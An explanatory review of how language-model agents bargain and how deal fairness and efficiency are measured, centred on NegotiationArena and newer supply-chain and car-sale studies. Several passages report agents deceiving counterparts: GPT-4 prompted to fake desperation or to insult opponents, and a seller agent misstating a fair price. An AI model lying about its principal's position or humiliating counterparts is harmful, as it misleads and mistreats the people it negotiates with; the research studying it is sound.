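# Fairness and payoff maximisation in negotiations between language-model agents

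## How do language-model agents bargain, and how is the fairness of a deal measured?

Automated negotiation is bargaining in which software makes and answers offers on behalf of a person or an organisation. Computer scientists built such programs well before language models existed, but those programs mostly exchanged structured bids. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can also argue, plead, bluff and explain itself in ordinary prose. Researchers call a model in this role an agent, and the person or organisation it represents its principal. They now run thousands of simulated negotiations between agents, partly to measure how much the two sides gain together and how that gain is divided. An agent can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

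### From a prompt to a negotiator

Before the talks begin, a language model receives a block of instructions, called a prompt, that assigns it a role, a private valuation and a goal. For example, it may be selling a camera for the best price it can get, but not below 40. The agent writes a message and an offer, the program that runs the experiment passes them to the other agent, and the two take turns until one accepts, one walks away or the turns run out. The model has no money at stake. The experimenter computes its "gain" afterwards from the valuation in the prompt and the terms of the deal.

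*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) describes one such set-up. The seller posts a listing price, the buyer answers, and the two alternate for at most ten rounds. In each turn, the model first writes reasoning that the opponent never sees, then issues up to three commands. These can make a binding offer, accept or reject one, send a non-binding message, look up past market prices or end the talks.

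In free conversation, an agent's statement that similar cameras sell for about 45 could be an offer, a hint or a remark about the market. Giving offers their own channel, separate from messages, removes this ambiguity, so a program can compute every payoff without a human reader. Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, got much the same result on their test platform, NegotiationArena, by making agents write in labelled fields.

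Other experiments changed the bargaining rules. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), the buyer and seller submit prices simultaneously in each round. Once the buyer's bid meets or exceeds the seller's ask, the sale goes through at the price halfway between them. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), the model negotiates with a simulated counterpart that has a hidden price limit, a degree of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. Neither side may take back a concession.

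The wording of the prompt matters at least as much as the rules. *TERMS-Bench* gives the tested agent a price limit but does not tell it how to bargain. Miceli-Barone and colleagues add a short persona, such as a budget-conscious shopper stocking up on rice. Bergemann and colleagues' prompt goes much further and includes expert advice, such as opening with an aggressive offer. An agent that then opens aggressively is following instructions, so its behaviour is poor evidence of what the model does by default, when it has a goal but no prescribed style or tactic.

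### Splitting a sum, agreeing a price, dividing several items

The simplest bargaining task is to split a sum of money, and its standard form is the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests a division, and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses it. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. If both players care only about money, the responder should accept any positive amount, and a proposer who foresees this should offer the smallest positive amount possible.

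People do not play that way. Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) ran the first experiment, with 4 or 10 German marks at stake, in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*. Falk's lecture slides, *Bargaining experiments*, report that the average offer was 37% of the money and the most common was an even split, made in 7 of 21 cases. When the players returned a week later, the average offer fell to 32%, and responders refused 5 of the 21 offers. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen (2004) later pooled 75 results from 37 papers in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* and found an average offer of 40%, with 16% of offers refused.

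The response to low offers matters most for bargaining agents. In *More than thirty years of ultimatum bargaining experiments*, Güth and Kocher (2013) found that responders almost always accept offers of 40 to 50%, and that acceptance drops quickly towards zero for offers below 20%. They also point out that, given these refusal rates, a proposer earns the most by offering around 40% or half. A purely selfish proposer who knows the refusal rates would therefore make a fairly generous offer, so generosity in this game is weak evidence of a taste for fairness.

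The dictator game separates the wish to share from the fear of rejection, because the second player cannot refuse. According to Falk, when the game was played for real money, the most common offer fell to zero, although some offers still clustered near an even split. So some people do want to share, but much of the remaining generosity in the ultimatum game is caution. The human benchmark also varies by place. Falk's slides list average ultimatum offers from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% in Lamelara, Indonesia. Language-model versions of the ultimatum game often add counteroffers, as NegotiationArena does, and a responder who can propose a better split has less reason to reject an offer and leave both players with nothing.

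In the second task, a buyer and a seller try to agree on a price for an item. Each has a price limit that the other usually cannot see. Researchers use this task a lot because the outcome is a single number and the arithmetic is easy.

In the third task, the sides divide several items that they value differently. The well-known Deal or No Deal dataset contains human dialogues over small sets of such items, and in the CaSiNo dataset, people negotiate over camping supplies. The division affects the total value of the deal as well as each side's share. If one camper needs water and the other needs firewood, giving each what they need leaves both better off than compromising on each item would.

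### How much there is to share

Suppose a seller will accept no less than 40 and a buyer will pay no more than 60. These limits are their reservation prices. Any price from 40 to 60 leaves both sides at least as well off as no sale, and negotiators call this range the zone of possible agreement. At a price *p*, the buyer gains 60 − *p* and the seller gains *p* − 40, so their combined gain, called the surplus, is 20 whatever price they agree on.

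The disagreement point is what each side gets if the talks fail. In most of these experiments it is zero, but outside the laboratory it rarely is. If the buyer can get the same camera elsewhere for 52, they have no reason to pay more than that here, so their reservation price falls from 60 to 52 and the surplus from this sale shrinks to 12.

Sometimes there is no surplus to divide. In about 35% of the cases that Bergemann and colleagues generated, the buyer's maximum price was below the seller's minimum, so the right result was to walk away. Any deal in such a case leaves at least one side worse off, so a high rate of completed deals is a bad result.

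Efficiency is the fraction of the available surplus that the two sides realise. In a plain sale, any price from 40 to 60 scores 100% and a failed negotiation scores zero. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, reports efficiency both on the raw surplus and after a discount for every round the talks took. If each extra round reduced the remaining gains by a tenth, a sale that closed two rounds late would realise 81% of the surplus.

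Perfect efficiency is also too strict a standard when the buyer's and seller's limits are private. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, in general, no trading rule can guarantee every worthwhile sale if it must respect both sides' limits, give neither a reason to lie and need no outside subsidy. Some worthwhile deals will therefore fail because the limits are private, even with better models.

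When agents bargain over several items, a deal can capture only part of the available value. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) sets out a test with two goods, A and B, and 100 units of each. The first agent values a unit of A at 2 and a unit of B at 1, and the second has the opposite values. Splitting each good evenly gives each agent 150, for a total of 300. If each agent instead takes all of the good it values more, each gets 200 and the total is 400. Both deals give the agents equal payoffs, so the even split is no fairer, and it realises only 75% of the available value. An agent that splits every item evenly will miss the better deal.

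### Measures of fairness

The most direct measure is the surplus share, which is one side's gain divided by the total surplus. At a price of 50 in the camera sale, each side gains 10 and has a share of 50%. At a price of 41, the buyer gains 19 and the seller gains 1, so their shares are 95% and 5%.

Researchers usually compute this share only over completed deals, which overstates how well hard bargainers do. A buyer's agent that holds out for a price of 41 and loses half its deals gets 95% of the surplus on the deals it completes, but averages only 9.5 per negotiation. It would have averaged 10 by settling at 50 every time.

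*From Chats to Markets*, a 2026 paper that introduces the AgenticPay benchmark, avoids part of this problem for deals with several terms. It divides each side's gain by the largest total the two could have reached, so the shares add up to 100% only when the deal wastes nothing. By this measure, the even split of A and B gives each agent 37.5%, and the remaining 25% is the possible gain that the deal wasted.

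Another option is the payoff gap, the difference between the two gains, which is 0 at a price of 50 and 18 at a price of 41. Miceli-Barone and colleagues report a signed version, the "seller's advantage", which is the seller's gain minus the buyer's and shows which role does better. Averaging the signed gap can hide uneven deals because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. If half the sales close at 41 and half at 59, the average advantage is zero and the average price is 50, even though one side gained 18 more than the other in every sale.

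Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which the 2025 paper *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* applies to negotiating agents. The study adds up the differences in gain between all pairs of agents and divides the sum by twice the squared number of agents times their average gain. For two agents, this simplifies to the gap between their gains divided by twice their total gain. At 41 that is 18 / 40, or 0.45. This is close to the worst possible score, because the coefficient cannot exceed 0.5 for two agents when neither loses by the deal. In national income statistics, 0.45 would indicate serious but middling inequality.

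Another measure is envy-freeness, which means that neither side would rather have what the other got. *Game-theoretic LLM* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses it for agents that divide items with private values. Suppose the first agent in the two-good example took all of A and half of B. The second would value its own half of B at 100 and the first agent's bundle at 200, so it would envy the first. Both the even split and the 200–200 deal are envy-free, so envy-freeness alone does not reveal that the even split is wasteful.

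Envy-freeness also works less well for sales than for dividing items, because it depends on both people starting with an equal claim to the goods, and in a sale one of them already owns the item. A buyer who values the camera at 60 and pays 41 gains 19, but would still prefer the seller's 41 in cash. The buyer envies the seller at any price above 30, and the seller will not go below 40, so every price the seller would accept fails the test.

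The Nash bargaining solution combines fairness with efficiency. It picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement points. In the camera sale, the product at a price of *p* is (60 − *p*) × (*p* − 40), which peaks at 100 when the price is at the midpoint, 50, and is 19 when the price is 41. For the two goods, the product is 22,500 under the even split and 40,000 when each agent takes the good it prefers, so this measure, unlike envy-freeness, shows that the even split is wasteful.

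Nash showed that maximising the product of the two sides' gains is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, which Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026) list in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*. The rule leaves no mutual gain unclaimed and treats two sides in identical positions identically. Its result does not depend on the units in which each side counts its gains, and does not change when options that would not have been chosen anyway are removed. The solution can also be read as a prediction, since Singh and colleagues note that rational negotiators who alternate offers approach it as they become very patient. Both readings assume that the sides know each other's limits. Where limits are private, Miceli-Barone and colleagues use the midpoint as a benchmark, without claiming that ideal players would reach it.

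The Nash solution takes the disagreement points as given. If the buyer again has the rival offer at 52, the recommended price drops from 50 to 46, halfway between 40 and 52. Each side gains 6 over its fallback, and the buyer gets a camera worth 60 for 46. Whether that is fair depends on whether one thinks the buyer deserves to profit from having an alternative, a question the Nash solution doesn't settle.

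These are the figures for the camera sale, with one intermediate price added:

| Outcome | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Buyer's surplus share | Payoff gap | Gini | Product of gains | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price 50 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| Price 45 | 15 | 5 | 75% | 10 | 0.25 | 75 | 100% |
| Price 41 | 19 | 1 | 95% | 18 | 0.45 | 19 | 100% |
| No deal | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0% |

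When talks fail (the bottom row), the payoff gap is zero, as it is at the fairest price, even though the agents lose all the gains from a deal. An agent that walked out of every negotiation would therefore score perfectly on this measure. The Gini formula divides zero by zero when talks fail, and coding the result as 0 creates the same problem.

A small gap between two agents' payoffs does not show that they cooperated. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* illustrates this in a related setting. The 2026 study had pairs of agents play a game in which each either cooperates or defects, and plotted equality within the pair against their joint welfare. The plot was V-shaped. Equality was highest when both agents cooperated and did well, and when both defected and did badly. This was almost inevitable, because two players who make the same choice in that game get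 the same payoff. Yet papers in this field often treat a small gap as a sign of prosocial behaviour.

The product of gains handles the bottom row better, since it falls to zero when there is no deal. But it is also zero when the sale goes through at a price of exactly 40, where the buyer gains 20 and the seller gains nothing. No single column of the table is enough, so a usable report needs at least one measure of division and one of efficiency.

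### Fair outcomes, fair dealing and what people accept

All the measures so far are based only on the final outcome. A sale at 50 gets a perfect score even if the buyer's agent falsely claimed that its principal could afford no more, and a sale at 41 scores lower even if the exchange was honest and the seller was in a hurry. Assessing whether the process was fair requires evidence from the transcript rather than the price.

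In one negotiation that Miceli-Barone and colleagues reproduce, the seller's agent would have accepted $1.29 for the goods but told the buyer that $1.95 was a fair price. The researchers gave another language model both sides' true limits and had it rate the honesty of each conversation from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful even against one's own interest). When they repeated the ratings with a second judge, the two judges ranked the experiments almost identically but gave different absolute scores, so the ratings are fairly reliable for comparing conditions but mean little individually.

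Whether the parties feel a deal is fair is a separate question, and it matters because people who feel cheated refuse deals. The 2025 paper *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* reviews human experiments and reports that equal benefit to each person predicts perceived fairness, often better than the absence of envy does. This supports using surplus shares and payoff gaps as rough guides to what people will accept.

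The measures in the table are only rough, because people also care how each side got its position. In experiments that Güth and Kocher describe, players first bid in an auction for the roles of proposer and responder. Even splits almost disappeared. Proposers had paid about twice as much for their role as responders had, and responders got about a third of the money. Every measure in the table would count that share as unequal, although it reflected what each side had paid.

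How people judge an offer also depends on whether a human or a model makes it. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?* (2026) asked people to judge choices that a model made on someone's behalf in the dictator and ultimatum games. People found a low offer in the dictator game less acceptable from a model than from a human. In the ultimatum game, they thought refusing a low offer was equally appropriate whether a model or a human had made it. They also found a generous offer less acceptable when it came from a model.

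## What did NegotiationArena measure, and did it find that models are aggressive?

NegotiationArena is a test platform for bargaining agents that Bianchi and colleagues released in early 2024. Aggressive tactics in bargaining include extreme opening offers, small concessions, threats, insults and feigned positions. Some agents on the platform insulted and deceived their opponents, but in an experiment where their prompts told them to. Many later papers on bargaining agents cite NegotiationArena, though not all for the same finding. Singh (2026), in *Bridging Semantics and Strategy*, writes that agents in this framework "frequently exhibit aggression biases", which suggests that the models bargain aggressively without being told to.

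### Three games and two scores

Bianchi and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 2 and Claude 2.1, all of them now several generations old. The agents played three games:

| Game | First player starts with | Second player starts with | Goal | Longest game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource exchange | 25 X and 5 Y | 5 X and 25 Y | Maximise total resources | 8 rounds |
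| Ultimatum | 100 dollars | Nothing | Negotiate a split | 8 rounds |
| Price | One item, which cost 40 | 100 in cash, willing to pay up to 60 | Seller: highest price. Buyer: lowest price | 10 rounds |

The price game has the same limits as the camera sale in the previous section, so the surplus is 20 and the midpoint is 50. Prices are in an invented currency called the ZUP. Neither player knows the other's limit, and the seller always makes the first offer.

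On every turn, an agent restated its name, resources and goal, reasoned in a field hidden from its opponent, and then wrote a message and a formal trade. Bianchi and colleagues required the restatement because the models sometimes invented resources and goals. The game ended when an agent wrote "ACCEPT" in the answer field or made a formatting error. A fifth model, Meta's Llama 2, could not follow these instructions, so the researchers left it out. They also adjusted the prompts until the Claude models made fewer mistakes.

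These prompts gave the agents a goal but no bargaining style, though they somewhat favoured greed. The resource-exchange prompt includes the line "More resources in general are always better" and states that there will be no future rounds. An agent with that prompt has no reputation to protect and no stated reason to care what the other side gets.

Each model played each of the others in both roles, making 12 pairings, and each pairing played 60 games of each kind. Bianchi and colleagues scored the results by win rate and average payoff. An agent wins a game if it ends up with more than its opponent, and its win rate is the percentage of games it wins, excluding ties. The average payoff is the agent's average gain per game, counting a collapsed negotiation as zero.

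Neither score measures fairness, and the win rate obscures how fair the splits were. It excludes ties, so in the ultimatum game it leaves out 50–50 splits along with every negotiation that ended without a deal. It counts a 51–49 split as a full win, the same as 99–1. In resource exchange, a trade that looks sensible can also count as a tie. If the first player swaps 10 X for 10 Y, both players end up with 15 of each, but the scoring only counts total units, and both still have 30.

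The average payoff is more informative, but an agent still scores higher by taking more. In resource exchange, the two agents always hold 60 units between them, so one can gain only what the other loses. In the other two games, every deal within the limits divides the same total, 100 dollars or 20 ZUP. An agent can therefore raise its payoff only by taking a larger share or avoiding a breakdown, and the score can't be used to tell a generous agent from an incompetent one.

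### How the agents bargained by default

In the price game, most pairs of models settled below 50, so the buyer usually got more than half of the surplus. GPT-4 was the best buyer. With no instructions on style, it paid 41 on average, which gave it 95% of the surplus. But a low price can come from a tough buyer or a soft seller, and some of the sellers were confused. In about a fifth of its price games, GPT-3.5 misread its goal as selling the item for exactly 40 rather than for as much as possible.

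In the ultimatum game, the first player nearly always came out ahead. Depending on the pairing, it won between 77% and 100% of the games that were not ties. That sounds like domination, but the first player's average payoff was only about 50 to 71 dollars, and in most pairings it was close to 60. Human proposers, who offer 40% on average, keep about the same. (The comparison is rough, because the agents could make counteroffers and their averages include collapsed talks.)

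It is also unclear how much of this advantage comes from moving first, since the first player starts with all the money. The second player usually did better in resource exchange, where both players start with 30 units, and in the price game, where the second player is the buyer.

Opening offers in the ultimatum game differed by model family. The two GPT models mostly offered about 50 of the 100 dollars. The Claude models' offers clustered around 50 and 10 dollars, and 10 is an extreme opening. Bianchi and colleagues comment that the GPT models could be seen as more "fair" and the Claude models as "low-ballers" or more strategic.

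The models bargained hard in some games without being told to, and larger sums made the splits more uneven. In one game over 100 dollars between two copies of Claude 2.1, the first player proposed an even split and eventually gave away 57 dollars. In another over a million dollars, the first player offered 1% and settled at 15%. GPT-4 showed the same tendency, and with ten billion dollars to divide, the first player kept almost 79% on average.

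GPT-4 was much less aggressive in other tests. Bianchi and colleagues ran 100 price games between two copies of it, drawing the seller's cost at random from 20 to 40 and the buyer's limit from 60 to 80. They found a rank correlation of 0.716 between the seller's first price and the final price, where 1 would mean that a higher opening price always came with a higher final price. They interpret this as anchoring, in which the first number named influences the final agreement. Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, found a similar link when they repeated the test with newer models.

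Opening and final prices would be somewhat correlated even without anchoring. A seller whose item cost 40 has reason to open higher than one whose item cost 20, and to refuse a low final price. Isolating the effect of the opening price would require varying it while keeping both sides' limits fixed.

In the same games, GPT-4's next offer tended to be close to the average of the last two offers, one from each side. People also split the difference this way, but it can divide the surplus unevenly even though it looks fair. Suppose the seller's cost is 40 and the buyer's limit is 60. If the seller opens at 54 and the buyer answers with 30, the midpoint is 42, and a sale at that price gives the buyer 18 of the 20 in surplus. Two agents that both aim for the middle can therefore reach a lopsided deal, which may partly explain why GPT-4 could buy so cheaply.

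GPT-4 also met sellers in the middle when this made no sense. In one variant, the buyer was willing to pay about ten times what the item had cost the seller. Such a buyer should accept the asking price or try to lower it, but in 41% of 100 trials it made a counteroffer above the asking price. The ordinary buyer did so in 11%. Adding an instruction to be "self-interested" made no significant difference. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 assumed it had to meet the other side halfway to succeed, even when the other side was already asking for less.

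In another variant, the seller valued the item at 60 and the buyer's limit was 40. The buyers still bought it, for more than 40. A buyer that cared only about its own payoff would have refused the deal.

A confused opponent could also make GPT-4 give money away. In one ultimatum game, GPT-4 opened with an even split and GPT-3.5 replied with an impossible trade in which both sides paid 50 dollars. GPT-4 pointed out the mistake and raised its offer to 60. GPT-3.5 repeated the error, then accepted when GPT-4 raised its offer to 70.

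As the responder in a one-round ultimatum game, GPT-4 accepted practically every positive offer, even 1 unit out of 10, which people usually refuse. Bianchi and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 sometimes named the ultimatum game in its private reasoning, so it may have been repeating the textbook advice to accept anything above zero. They then added one turn, so that the second player made the last offer and the first player decided whether to take it or get nothing. GPT-4 faced the same choice as before, but was now less likely to accept smaller offers. Whether it accepted low offers evidently depended on whether it recognised the game.

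### Telling one agent to insult or to beg

In the experiment on tactics, Bianchi and colleagues used GPT-4 for both players. The first player always had the ordinary prompt. The second had either the ordinary prompt or one with an added personality, and each version of the second player played 80 games of each kind.

The "cunning" prompt instructed the agent to be cunning and sly in its plan to get more, and continued, "Humiliate your opponent as much as possible. Insult them." The "desperate" prompt began "You must fake being desperate" and instructed the agent to beg. In the price game, the second player is the buyer, so the insults or begging were meant to lower the price.

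GPT-4 followed the instructions to act cunning or desperate. One cunning buyer called the seller's price laughable and opened at 10 ZUP, a quarter of the item's cost. A desperate buyer pleaded limited funds and asked to pay 45 ZUP. Its private reasoning shows that it chose an offer low enough to help but not so low that the seller would leave.

The contrast is clearest in the ultimatum game, where the ordinary and the cunning agent sometimes faced the same offer. When the first player offered 50, half the money, an ordinary GPT-4 reasoned that this was very generous and it should accept. A cunning one replied that 50 was barely an improvement, demanded at least 70 and eventually got 65.

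In NegotiationArena's best-known result on tactics, GPT-4 raised its payoff by about 20% against an ordinary GPT-4 by begging and pretending to be desperate. This is aggressive in the broad sense, because the agent lies about its position to get a larger share, but it isn't hostile.

Open hostility had a less impressive result in the ultimatum game. The ordinary second player almost never got more than half. The cunning one won 82% of the games that were not ties, yet its average payoff was around 49 dollars, about the same as the ordinary agent's. Some of its negotiations collapsed or ran out of time, and in those it got nothing. The arithmetic is simple:

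average payoff = (1 − failure rate) × payoff when agreed

Suppose the cunning agent got 65 dollars whenever it reached a deal, as it did in the game above. An average of 49 dollars would then mean that about a quarter of the talks failed (0.75 × 65 ≈ 49). The failure rate would be 18% if it got 60 dollars per deal, and 30% if it got 70. These rates are only illustrative, but they show how an agent can win most of the games that count without raising its average payoff.

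The opponent does much worse. With 65–35 deals and a quarter of the talks failing, the ordinary first player averages 26 dollars. Without the insults, it would have averaged about 51 if nearly all the talks had succeeded. The cunning agent would have halved its opponent's payoff and destroyed a quarter of the money without making its own principal any richer. The win rate doesn't reflect this because it excludes failed talks. In the same illustration, 60 of the 80 games end in a deal. If none of these is an even split, an 82% win rate means 49 wins, or 61% of all games.

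Bianchi and colleagues report that both personalities raised the average payoff in the other two games. The habit of splitting the difference may plausibly explain the price game. If a seller asks for 60 and then moves halfway towards the buyer's bid, a bid of 40 brings the price to 50, while a bid of 10 would bring it to 35. The seller can't go that low because its cost is 40, but the extreme bid still pulls the price down.

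The experiment shows that aggression can get an agent a better deal, and that an opponent with no instructions for handling it tends to yield. But it covers only one model, playing against itself in single games. An insulted agent could refuse a deal, but it could not warn others or choose a different partner next time.

Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, later tested a wider range of personalities in the same price game, with six models and 1,737 rounds. Sellers with no assigned personality sold at 47.5 on average, and buyers with none paid 51.0, so both did slightly worse than the midpoint. Competitive sellers got 56.0 and cunning sellers 55.1, while competitive buyers paid 46.4 and cunning buyers 47.0. Desperation helped buyers, who paid 46.7, but desperate sellers got 47.5, the same as sellers with no assigned personality.

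These averages pool opponents of every personality, so they do not show how two ordinary agents would do against each other, but they suggest that the benefit of a cunning prompt was not limited to GPT-4. The breakdowns seen in the ultimatum game did not reappear. Cunning agents had fewer draws than agents with no personality, although Jeon and colleagues count both failed talks and sales at exactly 50 as draws.

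More recent models can still be easy to exploit. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with no negotiation training captured only 15% of the available savings when the seller begged, and less than 5% when the seller was insulting.

### Where the "aggression bias" comes from

Singh makes the claim while surveying earlier research in a paper about a model that forecasts how negotiations end. The full sentence describes the aggression biases as "aimed at maximizing payoffs, explicitly trading off fairness for efficiency", and cites only Bianchi and colleagues.

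Insults from agents that were prompted to insult are not evidence of a bias, because a bias is a tendency that a model shows unprompted. The word "frequently" is also unsupported, because Bianchi and colleagues did not count threats, insults or bluffs in the default games, and they did not score the tone of the messages.

Some results do support the claim that models are aggressive. GPT-4 took nearly the whole surplus as a buyer, and the Claude models often opened with very low offers. Bianchi and colleagues also concluded from the sequence of offers in the ultimatum games between Claude 2.1 and GPT-4 that each agent appeared to be maximising its own payoff. But the concessions became smaller as the talks went on, which is consistent with splitting the difference. If every extreme opening offer counts as aggression, some of these models were sometimes aggressive by default. But the same default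 agents also bid above the asking price, bought at a loss and accepted offers of almost nothing in the one-round ultimatum game, which does not fit a general bias towards aggression.

The part about efficiency is wrong on the usual definition. Any agreed split in the ultimatum game distributes all 100 dollars, so an unfair split is no more efficient than a fair one. The cunning agent reduced efficiency because more of its negotiations ended without a deal. Singh may mean the agent's own payoff, but the cunning agent's payoff did not improve in that game.

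The error may have arisen because a phrase about another paper was mistakenly applied to NegotiationArena. In a comparison table in Singh's paper, the entry for NegotiationArena accurately lists payoff gains of up to about 20% "with tactics". The words "fairness/aggression biases" appear in the entry for a paper by Kwon and colleagues (2024), which Ríos and colleagues describe as an analysis of existing negotiation dialogues, with no live bargaining between agents.

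Two other papers from 2026 summarise the study differently, and neither attributes an aggression bias to the models. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* correctly cites it for the finding that tactics such as pretending to be desperate can improve payoffs by 20%. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* cites it for "comparatively limited strategic diversity", which fits GPT-4's habit of splitting the difference but leaves out the gap between the GPT and Claude models' opening offers.

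## How do newer models divide the surplus when nobody tells them how to bargain?

The models in NegotiationArena bargained hard in some games and gave money away in others. Newer models make fewer outright mistakes, but they differ in how they divide the surplus by default. When researchers give them a goal but no bargaining style, some split the gains almost evenly on average, and one leaves the buyer with more than 90%.

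### Nine models in one supply-chain game

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* compares nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in the same game. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. They negotiate a quantity and a total payment over at most ten rounds, and both get nothing if they don't agree. The buyer knows whether demand will be high (around 80 units) or low (around 40), but the seller knows only that the two are equally likely.

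The prompt tells each agent to maximise its payoff and prescribes no tactics. It also includes the claim that whoever proposes gets a larger share of the surplus, so it isn't completely neutral. Going first hardly mattered, though. Buyers got 54.1% of the surplus when they made the first offer and 52.8% when they didn't.

Each model played 240 games against a copy of itself. These are the buyer's average surplus shares:

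| Company | Strongest model | Middle model | Weakest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2: 37.9% | GPT-5-mini: 41.9% | GPT-4o-mini: 39.8% |
| Google | Gemini-3-Pro: 53.9% | Gemini-3-Flash: 51.4% | Gemini-2.5-Flash: 44.3% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max: 91.4% | Qwen3-32B: 66.8% | Qwen2.5-14B: 52.7% |

Individual deals varied widely, with a standard deviation of 36 percentage points, so the average of 53.5% over all nine models doesn't show a preference for even splits. Among the three strongest models, which never agreed to a loss, the standard deviation was still 30 points.

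The self-play shares in the table mostly show how much better a model does in one role than in the other. If the two roles were interchangeable, a model playing against its own copy would average 50% whether it was generous or ruthless. Qwen3-Max took 91.4% of the surplus as a buyer in self-play, but much of that share comes from facing a weak seller. As a seller against the other two companies' strongest models, it kept only 27.3%.

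An even average split reveals little about a model's motives. Of the three strongest models, Gemini-3-Pro opened most aggressively, claiming 82% to 92% of the surplus in games against the other companies' models, yet it had the most even average when two copies played each other, at 54–46. GPT-5.2 reasoned in terms of fair splits and covering costs, but two copies of it averaged 38–62.

### What rational players would do

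The supply-chain game has a feature that helps to separate fairness from ordinary self-interest, which is that delay costs money. The prompt tells both agents how patient each side is. At a patience of 0.9, a side's payoff keeps 90% of its value for each extra round, and at 0.4 it keeps only 40%. The economist Ariel Rubinstein worked out in 1982 how two rational, selfish players would divide a known surplus under these rules. If the buyer proposes first, then

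buyer's share = (1 − seller's patience) / (1 − buyer's patience × seller's patience)

If both sides have a patience of 0.9, the buyer's share is 0.1 / 0.19, or about 53%, when the buyer goes first, and 47% when the seller does. Two selfish players who calculated perfectly would therefore split the surplus almost evenly, so the buyer agents' average of 51.5% in this condition is no evidence that they cared about fairness.

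Unequal patience is a better test. When the buyer's patience was 0.9 and the seller's 0.4, a version of the theory that allows for hidden demand predicts that the buyer gets about 91% of the surplus. Buyer agents got 70.9%. With the patience values reversed, the theory predicts about 13% for the buyer, and buyer agents got 40.2%. The researchers call this compression towards an equal division, and all nine models showed it.

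But a model that ignored patience would show the same pattern. It would reach about the same split in both conditions, and any split between the theory's predictions of 13% and 91% would look like compression. The agents did respond to patience somewhat, since the buyer's share moved by 31 points between the two conditions, compared with the 78 the theory predicts. They may have leaned towards an even split, or they may have underestimated how much power the patient side had.

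The differences between companies' models remained when the prompts didn't mention patience. In those 540 games, buyers averaged 40% with OpenAI's models, 49% with Google's and 73% with Alibaba's. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), in which Claude agents traded books on behalf of the company's employees, also found that the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. In the supply-chain game, however, the patience values in the prompt changed the split more than switching models usually did.

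### The weaker buyer that earned more

One result in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* seems to show a strong model earning less because it divides the surplus more fairly. In an additional test with the study's three OpenAI models, the researchers raised the retail price from $60 to $120, which tripled the profit margin. As the buyer, GPT-5.2 then earned $2,059 per deal, while the much weaker GPT-4o-mini earned $3,349. GPT-5.2's deals also split the surplus more evenly, with 40.7% going to the buyer, against 67.1% for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers conclude that capability "promotes balanced outcomes rather than partisan ones".

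GPT-4o-mini's average of $3,349 as a buyer excludes the 15.4% of its games that ended without a deal and the 11.8% of its deals in which one side agreed to lose money. Including them lowers the average to $2,782. GPT-5.2 always reached a deal and its average stays at $2,059, so GPT-4o-mini, the weaker model, still comes out about 35% ahead.

A bigger problem is that the two buyers faced different sellers. GPT-5.2 bought from GPT-5.2, and GPT-4o-mini bought from GPT-4o-mini. For the GPT-4o-mini buyer's overall average to be as high as $2,782, the loss-making deals must have earned it roughly $2,800 each. The seller must therefore have lost money in many of those deals, and the buyer didn't need much skill to profit from them.

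Other results in the same study support this. At the original retail price, the two models' buyers got almost the same share, 39.8% and 37.9%. When GPT-5.2 negotiated with GPT-5-mini, the stronger model earned more in either role. Researchers would have to test both buyers against the same seller to find out whether GPT-5.2's even deals cost its principal money.

The researchers also used the higher retail price to test where the models' habits come from. They reason that a rational agent would bargain harder with more money at stake, while a habit acquired in training would produce the same percentages at any scale. GPT-5.2's share as a buyer barely moved, from 37.9% to 40.7%. But the amount at stake does not appear in Rubinstein's formula, so perfectly rational players would also keep the same percentages, and the stable share doesn't show which explanation is right.

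### Knowing what the other side wants

Bargaining over price alone gives an agent little room for strategy. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) used a richer task, the sale of a car with ten terms to settle, including price, model, colour, warranty and delivery date. Both sides were copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, and the researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. Each agent received its own random priorities. In some games, one or both agents also received a ranked list of the other side's priorities.

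The researchers ran 100 games in each condition and scored each side from 0 (the point at which it would walk away) to 1 (its ideal deal). Each side has its own scale and both can score high in the same game, so these scores are not shares of the surplus.

| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Talks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
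| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Sellers did worse when they knew what the buyer wanted. The scores in the table appear to cover completed deals only, so the real loss was probably larger. If failed talks count as zero, the seller's average drops from 0.39 to 0.31 when only the seller has the information. The buyer's average hardly changes, because better deals make up for the extra failures.

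The agents had understood the information. The researchers had another language model read each agent's private reasoning and compare its beliefs with the other side's real priorities. By the middle of the talks, informed buyers were right more than 70% of the time. Informed sellers took longer to use the information in their reasoning.

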